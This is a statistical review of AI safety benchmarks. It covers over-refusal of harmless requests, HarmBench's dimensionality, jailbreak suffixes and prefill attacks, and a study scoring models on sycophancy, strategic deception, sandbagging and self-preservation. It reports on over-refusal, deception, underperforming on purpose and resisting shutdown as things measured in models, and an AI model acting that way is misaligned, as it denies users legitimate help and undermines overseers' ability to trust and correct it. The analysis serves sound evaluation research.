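Models can also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two differences. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, and let *z* convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Discrimination and threshold are then

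$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

A model with a higher *c* refuses less of everything. Rearranging gives $z(H)=d'/2-c$ for refusing harmful requests and $-z(F)=d'/2+c$ for answering harmless ones. Better discrimination raises both scores, whereas a change of threshold raises one and lowers the other. Across a pool of models, the covariance of the two scores is therefore

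$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d')}{4}-\operatorname{Var}(c)$$

The sign of the correlation depends on whether models differ more in discrimination or in threshold. If the two are unrelated across models, a correlation of −0.7 means that thresholds account for 85% of the variance in each score and discrimination for 15%. This is only a rough guide, because the 2PL abilities are on a similar but not identical scale. Random error also pulls correlations toward zero, so the true share for thresholds could be higher.

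The formula also helps explain conflicting results elsewhere. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the over-refusal benchmark, found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test prompts automatically, reports 0.84. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, although a pure threshold account predicts a strong negative one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models that issued instructions to a care robot, found a correlation of −0.10.

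A correlation near zero can arise even if models have thresholds, because large enough differences in how well they tell toxic requests from harmless ones can cancel the thresholds' effect. Al Hasan and Biswas's pool included Airavata, a model built for India that refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave harmful responses to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.8% and 0.2%, so a difference in threshold alone can't explain the gap between the two models. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, which makes their safety measure depend less on refusing.

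The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Cui and colleagues built the hard part of OR-Bench from harmless prompts that several leading models had refused. These prompts are close to strict models' refusal thresholds by design, so differences in threshold strongly affect which models refuse them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this hard set, so their correlation of about −0.7 describes borderline requests. The trade-off could be much weaker for everyday requests that almost every model answers.

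Ai2, a research institute, applied an IRT-based tool called BenchMIRT to WildJailbreak, which mixes jailbreaks with harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were more closely associated with a safety dimension, and the harmless ones with general reasoning. This suggests a competing explanation, that a model over-refuses partly because it misunderstands the request. Misunderstanding would lower discrimination, which worsens both scores in the formula above. Misunderstanding alone can't explain a strong negative correlation, but it could explain why the correlation isn't closer to −1.

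*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the refusal threshold, *c*, can move. It tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the user's message. Under prompts that stressed refusing instead of answering, *c* fell in all 13 models, from an average of 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, close to the study's average, that drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on *d′*. The models differed greatly from one another in both *c* and *d′*, although the three proprietary models answered only about 30 requests each. Refusal strictness is a fair name for what dominates HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard,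 but a profile that reported only strictness would leave out how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Factors that coincide with scoring methods

The evidence for the other two traits is weaker because each depends on only two benchmarks. A factor with two benchmarks adds little to the correlation between them, which is 0.52 for the truthfulness pair and 0.58 for AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Something the two benchmarks share other than the trait could also produce the factor.

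The benchmarks in each group share a type of scorer, as the table at the start of this section shows. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, string matching scored both in the contextual-harm pair, and a classifier and a similarity measure, both small neural networks, scored the truthfulness pair. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list the scorer for each benchmark and describe the factors elsewhere in the paper, but they don't connect the two.

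The match between scorers and factors is most suspicious where benchmarks with similar content fall under different factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues label five benchmarks as tests of refusing harm. The three scored by language models group together, while the other two, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, each join a different factor. Randomly splitting the eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the scorers once in 210 times. That figure overstates the evidence, since content also groups benchmarks and the classifier and the similarity measure are quite different programs, but the match would still be a notable coincidence.

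String matching detects refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it could create a factor out of differences in how models word their refusals. It misses refusals that change the subject or offer safer help, and it can count an answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. Models that favor stock phrases would then score higher on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC than their behavior warrants.

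The contextual-harm factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, so strictness explains part of the 0.58 correlation between the two benchmarks. If both benchmarks load equally on their factor and on no other, strictness accounts for about 0.25 and leaves 0.33. To explain the remaining 0.33, a shared scoring effect would need to make up about a third of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

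Cui and colleagues provide some evidence against an effect of that size. On samples of responses, keyword matching differed from GPT-4's judgments by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Health-ORSC-Bench* that recent models increasingly avoid flat refusals. A small error rate can also matter a great deal when scores are near the maximum. If most models refuse between 95% and 99% of a benchmark's requests, a scoring error of two percentage points is half as large as that range.

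*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) compares human raters with a small classifier trained on responses from six models. The raters found 0.3% of LLaMA-2's responses and 9.1% of ChatGLM2's harmful, while the classifier found 1.2% and 7.1%. The classifier ranked the six models in nearly the same order but narrowed the gap between the best and the worst by about a third. It was also much less accurate at identifying the type of response for LLaMA-2 than for GPT-4, so its errors depend on a model's style. Style can also affect TruthfulQA's scorer, BLEURT-20, which rates how closely an answer resembles reference answers.

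Overlapping content could instead explain the truthfulness pair. Do-Not-Answer accepts three kinds of safe response, one of which is to reject a false assumption in the question, such as that evolution means people descend directly from monkeys. About a sixth of its 939 questions concern misinformation. A model that recognizes misconceptions should do well on both benchmarks, whoever scores them.

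The content explanation is weaker for contextual harm. AdvBench consists largely of blunt requests for harmful material, with little context to interpret. Health-ORSC-Bench contains 31,920 harmless health prompts and 2,306 harmful ones, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't specify which kind their 200 items are. The Health-ORSC-Bench score correlates positively with AdvBench, which suggests that it rewards refusing. If so, it should measure the same strictness as HarmBench. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant dimension in a factor analysis of refusals across different kinds of harm, with a first eigenvalue 7.4 times the second. Health questions alone would therefore be unlikely to need their own factor.

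Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider contextual harm distinct because AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't show the refusal group's trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. The missing trade-off could reflect a real difference. A blunt request exceeds almost any refusal threshold, so failures may come mainly from models with little safety training, which discriminate poorly. By the formula above, greater variation in discrimination would cancel the trade-off. But scoring errors unrelated to over-refusal would also weaken it, so its absence doesn't establish that contextual harm is distinct.

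Differences in scoring method can't explain the negative correlations inside the refusal group, where language models scored every benchmark. A judge that gave higher scores to some models' style would raise their results on both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, which would make the correlation positive. A judge that misclassified one model's cautious answers as refusals could make it negative, because that model would gain points on HarmBench and lose them on OR-Bench-Hard. But Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges from different developers score the same responses, and the judges agreed closely on over-refusal, although much less on harmful compliance. Such errors are therefore probably too small to produce a correlation of −0.7. Differences in scoring method also can't explain why contextual harm correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. Different scorers produced those two measures, so the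 correlation more likely reflects the models' behavior.

None of the methods for counting factors can separate a trait from a scoring effect, but rescoring the saved responses would test whether contextual harm is a product of string matching, without any new queries to the 134 models. One language model could judge every response on all eight benchmarks, using the reference answers for TruthfulQA. A second judge from another developer should repeat the scoring, since a single judge may have biases that affect everything it scores. Running string matching on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would also help. If contextual harm is a product of string matching, AdvBench and Health-ORSC should join the refusal group once a language model scores them, and HarmBench should move toward AdvBench when string matching scores both. If the same benchmarks stay together whatever the scorer, that would support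 contextual harm as a separate trait much better than the current scores can.

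## HarmBench and the tendency to refuse harmful requests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model a single HarmBench score, which makes sense only if the benchmark's items all measure the same thing. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is one trait even within this benchmark, and concluded that one dimension can't account for the responses. The evidence supports their conclusion, but less strongly than some of their comparisons suggest, and most of the evidence comes from items that ask for copyrighted text.

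### Which benchmarks still separate the models

The responses come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced in *HELM Safety* (2024). Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each response on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages the ratings and rescales them so that 1 is the best score. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges partly because other candidates refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one model's HarmBench responses.

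Stewart and colleagues analyzed the 81 models with complete data in a recent release and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. A refusal that one judge marked down by one point therefore counts as a failure, just like full compliance. By this standard, the models passed 67% of HarmBench's items on average. The analysis kept 398 of the 400 items.

Three other datasets on the leaderboard also test refusal of harmful requests: AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest. Their pass rates of 92% to 94% were too high for an item-level analysis. At a pass rate of 93%, only five or six of the 81 models fail a typical item. If two such items were unrelated, the expected number of models failing both would be 0.4, so whether the items look related can depend on a single model. HarmBench has more variation, but much of it comes from weaker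 models. Open-weight models passed 51% of its items on average, OpenAI's models 87% and Anthropic's 89%.

The leaderboard gives the model each HarmBench request directly, so the audit covers plain requests and not resistance to jailbreaks. The original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page.

### The one-trait model that lost to a simpler one

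Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times with different splits. Their main measure, log-loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the IRT model assigned to the actual response. Lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give about 0.63.

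| IRT model | Dimensions | Log-loss, hidden responses | Average probability of a hidden response | Log-loss, fitted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 62.5% | 0.466 |
| 1PL | 1 | 0.330 | 71.9% | 0.314 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 72.5% | 0.292 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.287 | 75.1% | 0.244 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 10 | 0.284 | 75.3% | 0.247 |
| 1PL by type of request | 3 | 0.263 | 76.9% | 0.244 |
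| 2PL by type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77.3% | 0.225 |
| 2PL by topic | 7 | 0.255 | 77.5% | 0.218 |

The average probability is a geometric mean, and the last column can be derived from the published AIC values by removing the penalty for parameters. In the exploratory models, every item can depend on every dimension. The three-dimensional models in the lower rows assign each item in advance to a type defined in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *HarmBench* (2024). There are 199 standard items (direct requests), 99 contextual items (requests set in a longer scenario) and 100 copyright items (requests for protected text). The seven-dimensional model sorts the items by topic, such as cybercrime or harassment.

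Log-loss falls from 0.470 with the one-trait 2PL to 0.258 with more dimensions, but this comparison probably overstates the case for more dimensions, since the 2PL also did much worse than the 1PL. That shouldn't happen, because the 1PL is a 2PL with equal slopes, so the 2PL can match any fit the 1PL achieves.

The 2PL predicted the hidden responses worse than the 1PL did, and it also did worse on the responses used to fit it, by 0.466 to 0.314. Overfitting could explain only the first result, because an overfitted 2PL would have beaten the 1PL on the responses used to fit it. The fitting procedure must therefore have missed the best 2PL by a wide margin. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports an ordinary case of overfitting, in which richer IRT models had a better BIC than the 1PL on three of four categories of items but predicted held-out responses worse.

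The software may be part of the reason. Stewart and colleagues used the *py-irt* package (Lalor and Rodriguez, 2022). It approximates the plausible values of each parameter with simple distributions and uses priors, so a poor approximation or an unsuitable prior can keep the slopes away from better values. Stewart and colleagues started each fit from twenty random points, but that doesn't help if all twenty runs go wrong in the same way.

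The 2PL is often hard to fit reliably with small pools of language models. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which used 12 models, BIC favored the 2PL on four benchmarks, but on all four the 2PL fits had poor diagnostics while the 1PL fits behaved well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that its 2PL never converged with 15 models, and mentions a guideline of at least 200 test-takers. The 2PL can do better with more models and suitable priors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their 2PL beat the 1PL on all eight of their benchmarks, including HarmBench.

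The one-trait 2PL is the wrong baseline, and replacing it with the 1PL removes two-thirds of the apparent gain from adding dimensions. The best one-trait model, the 3PL, trails the three-dimensional 2PL by 0.064. The 1PL trails its own three-dimensional version by almost the same amount, 0.067. A properly fitted one-trait 2PL might narrow the gap further, since it could give flatter slopes to items that have little to do with the main trait.

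The remaining gap is modest, but in every split the worst run of the three-dimensional 2PL beat the best run of the 3PL. Still, a single trait, together with each item's own curve, accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement over predicting 67% every time. Stanford AIMS fitted a one-trait 1PL to HarmBench responses from the same release and also found that it predicted well. The model gave a hidden pass a higher probability of passing than a hidden failure 92% of the time.

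The exploratory results are weak evidence about the number of dimensions. Log-loss stays near 0.28 from two dimensions to ten, which could suggest that two are enough, but the exploratory fits probably also fell short of the best possible fit. The exploratory three-dimensional model fitted its own training data worse than the version with assigned types (0.243 against 0.225), even though it could have reproduced that version by setting the unneeded slopes to zero.

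The hidden responses also came from language models whose responses to other items had been used to fit the IRT models. The pool includes closely related models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning, so their shared peculiarities may account for part of the gap. Hiding whole families of models would be a harder test.

### Copyright requests and the rest

In the three-dimensional model, the standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785. The copyright factor correlates less strongly with each, at 0.451 with the standard factor and 0.603 with the contextual factor.

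Stewart and colleagues attribute this to memorization, arguing that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized during training and not on whether it classifies the request as harmful. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it may pass without refusing. If larger models memorize more, they could fail more copyright items even while they refuse more dangerous requests, which would weaken the correlation.

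This explanation is plausible, but Stewart and colleagues did not test it. The scoring could also be responsible, because judges may disagree over whether reciting a poem is harmful, and under the strict rule a single lost point is a failure. Developers may also have different policies on copyrighted text. Comparing the responses with the protected texts would show which models copied, which refused and which did not know the words.

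To test whether copyright explained everything, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared a one-trait 2PL with a 2PL that has separate standard and contextual factors. Log-loss fell from 0.293 with one trait to 0.278 with two factors, and the two-factor model did better in all five splits. Roughly calculated, that 0.015 improvement on the remaining 298 items would account for only about 0.011 of the 0.064 gap over all 398, so most of the gap comes from separating out copyright.

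Even the 0.015 gain may be an overestimate, because the baseline is again the one-trait 2PL. Stewart and colleagues chose it because the two-factor model contains it as a special case, so the comparison should isolate the second factor. But that works only if both fits are close to their best. On the full set of items, the failed fit lowered the one-trait 2PL's score by at least 0.140. The problem was probably milder without the copyright items, since 0.293 is a respectable score, but a failure one-tenth as large would account for the entire gain. Repeating the comparison with one-factor and two-factor 1PLs would be an easy way to check.

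The seven-dimensional model is another reason for caution. It groups standard and contextual items together by topic, yet it predicted the hidden responses as well as the model that separates them by type. Both models separate copyright items from the rest. Dividing the remaining items by topic works about as well as dividing them by type of request, so the leftover structure doesn't point to a specific trait for contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues also say that the result supports some remaining structure but doesn't establish two distinct constructs.

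Results from other datasets also leave it unclear whether refusal is a single trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found one strongly dominant dimension of refusal in its main dataset. In a second dataset, the first eigenvalue was only 3.3 times the second, which the paper calls borderline evidence for a single dimension. HarmBench, as the leaderboard scores it, combines at least two things, declining dangerous requests and not reproducing copyrighted text. It is not yet known whether declining dangerous requests is itself more than one trait.

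Resistance to jailbreaks is a better candidate for a separate trait than refusal of contextual requests. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on HarmBench with and without GCG suffixes, which are strings of text, meaningless to people, that an algorithm selects to make models comply. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the direct requests (0.898 to 0.849) but much lower when the suffixes were added (0.602 to 0.765). If one trait governed all the responses and a higher level always improved the chance of passing, the same model would have the higher expected score both times, even if the suffixes made the test harder. Binary scoring can't have caused the reversal, because the scores are averages of ratings that weren't converted to pass or fail. However, these suffixes were designed to transfer from some models to others, and they may work best on models that resemble the ones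 used to develop them. If so, the reversal could reflect how the models respond to this one attack and not their general resistance to jailbreaks.

### An eigenvalue check that one trait could fail

Stewart and colleagues also compared the eigenvalues of HarmBench's correlation matrix with those of random pass/fail data with the same pass rates. Several eigenvalues after the first exceeded the random ones. They count this as evidence against a single trait, reasoning that one factor plus noise should produce only one large eigenvalue.

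For pass/fail scores, that depends on the correlation coefficient. The paper mentions only an "item-correlation matrix", without specifying whether the correlations are phi or tetrachoric. Phi is more likely, because general-purpose software computes it from zeros and ones, and the packages the paper lists have no standard function for tetrachoric correlations.

If the matrix contains phi coefficients, a difficulty factor could easily pass the check, because the random items, like shuffled data, have no trait in common. Suppose that 398 items measure one trait, with a third of them at each of three pass rates (10%, 50% and 90%) and with underlying tendencies that correlate at 0.5. The second eigenvalue of the phi matrix would be about 20, compared with about 10 for unrelated items answered by 81 models. Only one spurious factor passes here, so the example doesn't fully explain why several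 factors passed in HarmBench. More closely related items would produce more spurious factors, and clusters of related models might too.

*Factor retention in ordered categorical variables* (Brandenburg, 2024) shows that the number of factors found can depend on the comparison data. In its example, 150 people took a logical reasoning test with 35 pass/fail items, which supposedly measures one trait. Brandenburg evaluated Achim's Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test, which simulates data containing the factors found so far. The original version simulates continuous scores, and it found three factors. Two adapted versions, whose simulated data also matched the items' pass rates, found one. Stewart and colleagues' random data had the opposite defect, since they matched the pass rates but contained no common factor.

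Even with corrected comparison data, the check would not be decisive, because HarmBench has only 81 models. In Brandenburg's simulations with 100 test-takers, every method found the right number of factors in fewer than half of the pass/fail datasets.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same items

The other part of the audit compares developers. If HarmBench measures a single trait, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same level of that trait should be equally likely to pass any item. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and compared the developers within each band. They flagged 13 of the 398 items because the developers differed on them by more than chance would explain. When they matched models separately on their standard, contextual and copyright scores, only one item was still flagged.

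This pattern would arise if the single score mixed several behaviors. But Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores depend on the same items being tested, so matching on them can hide real differences between developers. Models from one developer are also not independent of each other. And if the single-score matching used the poorly fitted one-trait 2PL, as seems likely, some of the 13 flags could come from errors in the ability estimates.

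### What the uncut ratings could add

The public data still contain the intermediate ratings, as Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page notes for one of the three saturated datasets. Stewart and colleagues preferred pass/fail scores because a graded model adds several thresholds per item without adding any language models to estimate them from. That is a fair concern, but analysts could use the ratings without a graded model by lowering the passing score from 1 to, say, 0.75 and refitting the one-dimensional and three-dimensional 1PLs. If copyright still separated from the rest, the strict passing score could not be the cause. If the separation shrank sharply, the factor would depend heavily on responses that one judge had marked down slightly.

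A graded response model, which gives each item a threshold for every step of the rating scale, would use all the information in the ratings, but it may not change the ranking of models much. When *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* fitted one to ratings from 1 to 5, the model's ability estimates correlated at 0.952 with those of a pass/fail 1PL model, because most ratings were at one end of the scale or the other.

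The choice of method matters more for counting traits. *Risky Business* (van der Eijk and Rose, 2015) simulated 2,400 sets of rating-scale items, each set measuring a single trait, and ordinary factor analysis very often reported more than one. *Overfactoring in rating scale data* found in simulations that graded response models were less prone to this error than factor analysis.

In the three saturated datasets, the ratings before the pass/fail cutoff can't separate the responses that passed, because a pass already means the top rating from both judges. Asking each model the same question several times would break some of these ties and reduce noise that can hide a common trait. In a one-trait simulation, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that the first principal component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. The leaderboard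 has only one response per prompt, so a weak first component in its data would not be evidence of a second trait.

With separate ratings from the two judges, researchers could also check whether the copyright factor appears in both GPT-4o's ratings and Llama's when each set is analyzed alone. If it did, disagreement between the judges could not have created it. A bias shared by both judges still could have, and only human raters or a direct comparison with the protected texts would reveal that bias.

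## A general alignment factor across 37 behaviours

Stewart and colleagues found more than one dimension after converting HarmBench's graded ratings to pass or fail. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used graded ratings to test 24 language models on 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, strategic deception and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They found only one dimension and concluded that alignment is a single construct, comparable to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Pass/fail scoring can't have affected this count, so the main risk is that the analysis found too few traits, either by merging separate ones or by missing them.

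### One component from 37 behaviors

The benchmark has 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which a simulated user puts the model under growing pressure. In one sycophancy scenario, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber lost money for years too, then mentions raising $2 million for an earlier company. The model does well if it keeps objecting. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 using criteria written for that scenario.

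Petrova and Burden dropped 27 scenarios on which every model got the same score, averaged the rest by behavior, and ran a principal components analysis on the resulting table of 24 models by 37 behaviors. Of the 666 pairs of behaviors, 95.3% correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.54. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Parallel analysis kept only the first, whose eigenvalue of 22.28 exceeded the 95th percentile for random data, 5.34. Strategic deception tied for the highest loading, at 0.963. Because a high score always means good conduct, this loading means that the models that deceive least also do well on most other behaviors. Sycophancy loaded at 0.885, sandbagging had the lowest positive loading, 0.232, and self-preservation loaded at −0.113.

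Petrova and Burden consider the structure robust because several indicators agree, including a Cronbach's alpha (an index of internal consistency) of 0.978. But these indicators are mostly the same fact in different forms. For *k* standardized scores with an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r},\qquad \lambda_1\;\ge\;1+(k-1)\,\bar r$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the first eigenvalue. With 37 scores and an average correlation of 0.54, alpha has to be about 0.978 and the first eigenvalue at least 20.4, whether the behaviors measure one trait or several related ones.

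Chance does not plausibly explain the general factor. The 24 models come from only nine developers, but even nine independent models with unrelated scores would rarely produce a first eigenvalue much above 10. The models clearly differ along one broad dimension, though it is uncertain what that dimension is and whether it hides others.

### Behaviors near the top of the scale

Graded scores can reach a ceiling too. The models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on sandbagging, which leaves little variation to correlate with other behaviors. Each behavior has about 24 scenarios, so one conversation scored 1 instead of 5 lowers a model's average by about 0.17. On evaluation awareness, which also averaged 4.83, the best and worst models differed by only 0.60. Chance can therefore account for much of the difference between models, and chance differences don't correlate with scores on other behaviors. If a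 behavior would load at 0.9 without noise, but only a tenth of the variance in its scores reflects real differences between models, its loading drops to $0.9\times\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.28.

The paper's appendix gives means for the hardest and easiest behaviors, which can be set beside their loadings:

| Behavior | Average score | Gap between best and worst model | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | 2.56 | 3.78 | 0.809 |
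| Commercial optimization | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.801 |
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 3.68 | 0.963 |
| Sycophancy | 3.07 | 2.44 | 0.885 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 | 3.68 | 0.928 |
| Prefill attacks | 3.17 | 2.96 | 0.493 |
| Self-preferential bias | 4.58 | 0.74 | 0.496 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| Harmful content | 4.65 | 1.00 | 0.663 |
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
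| Sandbagging | 4.83 | not reported | 0.232 |

Loadings average 0.81 for the six hard behaviors and 0.44 for the five easy ones. Across all eleven, average score and loading correlate at −0.80, although using only extreme cases exaggerates the relationship. The ceiling on scores probably explains much of why sandbagging and evaluation awareness seem unrelated to the rest, so their low loadings are poor evidence for deciding whether they are separate traits or part of the general factor.

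Prefill attacks don't fit this pattern. In these attacks, someone writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model will continue in the same direction. Scores varied widely, from 1.80 to 4.76, yet the loading on the general factor was only 0.493. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the top model overall, scored just 3.36. On HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini switched order when evaluators added adversarial suffixes. These results make resistance to technical attacks a better candidate for a second trait than any behaviour with scores near the maximum.

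Self-preservation's loading of −0.113 is harder to interpret. Petrova and Burden show the behavior's average only as a point on a chart. It is missing from their lists of behaviors averaging below 3.5 and above 4.5, which suggests a value in between, but the second list also leaves out sandbagging, so it may be incomplete. With 24 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the loading could easily be zero.

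Petrova and Burden nevertheless suggest a tension between pursuing goals persistently, which makes a model useful, and accepting shutdown. They also write that models high on the general factor show less self-preserving behavior. Their scoring implies the reverse. A model that supports human control gets a 5, so a negative loading would mean that the generally better models did slightly worse on this behavior. In the scenario they publish, the model is asked whether it would want people to remove its kill switch. This tests attitudes, while most of the other published examples test what a model does under pressure. That difference in method could by itself weaken the correlations.

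### Could a second factor have passed?

A dominant first factor leaves less variance for later factors, which makes it hard for their eigenvalues to exceed those from random data. Here, the first eigenvalue accounts for 22.28 of the 37 units of variance, leaving 14.72 for all the others. In random data of this size, the second eigenvalue would average about 4, so a second factor would need 27% of the remaining variance to match it. The actual second eigenvalue was about 2.9.

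Parallel analysis could easily miss a real second trait. Suppose half the behaviors measure one trait, half measure another, and the two traits correlate at 0.8. If behaviors correlate at 0.60 within each half and 0.48 across the halves, the overall average correlation is 0.54, as in the real data. In samples of 24 models, the second eigenvalue would average roughly 3.4, so parallel analysis would usually discard the second trait.

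A fairer comparison would use data simulated from a single trait, which Petrova and Burden did not try. A rough calculation from their published loadings suggests that one trait plus independent noise would give a second eigenvalue of about 2.5. The observed value of 2.9 doesn't clearly favor one trait or two. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor structure may be unstable because they had fewer models than behaviors, and that others need to replicate it with more models.

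The choice of behaviors also limits what the analysis can find. None of the 37 behaviors is over-refusal, although *Alignment Leaderboard*, the website that publishes Petrova and Burden's results, warns that a model extremely cautious about harmful content might refuse legitimate requests. A trade-off between caution and helpfulness therefore could not have appeared as a separate dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who retained three traits, included a benchmark on which models lose points for refusing, so the two studies' results are compatible.

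### One judge for every conversation

A general factor could also come from the judge. When a rater's overall impression influences separate ratings, psychologists call it a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays and found that sub-scores given in one call reflected a common impression. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges' halo was larger than that of trained human raters. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports a more extreme case on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses language models as judges. Factor correlations were above 0.93 for most of the judging criteria, so criteria with different names were measuring almost the same thing.

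Petrova and Burden's design prevents the simplest form of halo effect. The judge scored each conversation for only one behavior, so its impression of that conversation couldn't affect the scores for other behaviors. But the judge could still respond to a model's style. If it favors a measured tone with many caveats, a model that always writes that way will score higher on all 37 behaviors.

Two checks provide evidence against a large bias in Claude's scoring. People rated 50 of the conversations, five raters to each, and their average scores correlated with Claude's at 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rescored about 450 conversations, and their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but GPT-5.2 put the gap at 0.39 and Gemini at 0.35. Petrova and Burden argue that a mere preference for Claude's style would not have appeared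 in all three judges. This is a good argument against favoritism, but it is weaker against the possibility that all three judges share a bias toward the same style, and Petrova and Burden list shared blind spots among their limitations.

More worryingly, agreement between the human raters and the judge was low on which of a scenario's criteria for failure each conversation had met. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.11 in the paper and 0.33 on the leaderboard site, which attributes the low figure to how seldom conversations met those criteria. Agreement on the criteria for passing was much better, at 0.69 and 0.66. If a judge reaches the right score without noticing the specific fault, that score may partly reflect a general impression.

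An impression is unlikely to account for most of the factor, though. The models' overall averages range from 2.92 to 4.66. To create most of that range, the judge would have to misjudge models by around a point, always in the same direction for a given model. Its scores for single conversations differed from the human averages by only 0.54 points on average, and some of that error would cancel out over hundreds of scenarios.

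Repeating the factor analysis with a second judge would give a firmer answer, but the 450 rescored conversations, about 2% of the total, are far too few for that. With a full second set of scores, analysts could correlate one judge's sycophancy scores with the other's deception scores, so that one judge's bias could not by itself link the two behaviors. GPT-5.2 would be a useful second judge because its scores averaged 0.63 points lower than Claude's. Fewer behaviors would then score near the ceiling, and sandbagging's loading should rise if the ceiling had kept it low.

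### Capability and shared training

More capable models may do better on safety tests simply because they understand the situation better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) made this worry prominent. It measured general ability as the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, then computed that measure's rank correlation with safety benchmarks across chat models. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which the paper calls safetywashing. But MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games, correlated at −0.50, so not every safety score rises with capability.

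Petrova and Burden tested this explanation by correlating models' scores on the general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability available for 19 of the 24 models. The correlation was 0.72, so capability and the general factor share about 52% of their variance. They reply that nearly half the variance remains unexplained. With only 19 models, however, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the shared variance could be from about 16% to 78%.

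If the 0.72 figure is accurate and capability affects each behavior in proportion to its loading, removing capability would lower the average correlation between behaviors from 0.54 to about 0.36. The first component would still explain more than a third of the variance, so capability is probably a large part of the general factor but not all of it.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this kind of removal to a much larger pool of 4,395 open models, using 19 sets of reasoning problems and no safety tests. Removing the part of each score that model size could predict lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis then suggested six factors instead of five. Kearns concludes that the general factor in such data is best explained as a proxy for model size, but most of the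 correlation remained after the adjustment.

In Kearns's other comparison, converting bounded scores changed the factors. A standard factor model gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns converted the scores to a log-odds scale with an allowance for guessing, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%. A model that also included size, to separate it from ability, gave 41% and 36%, so the conversion accounts for nearly all of the split. Petrova and Burden's averages are also bounded, at 1 and 5, and a similar conversion might change their factors.

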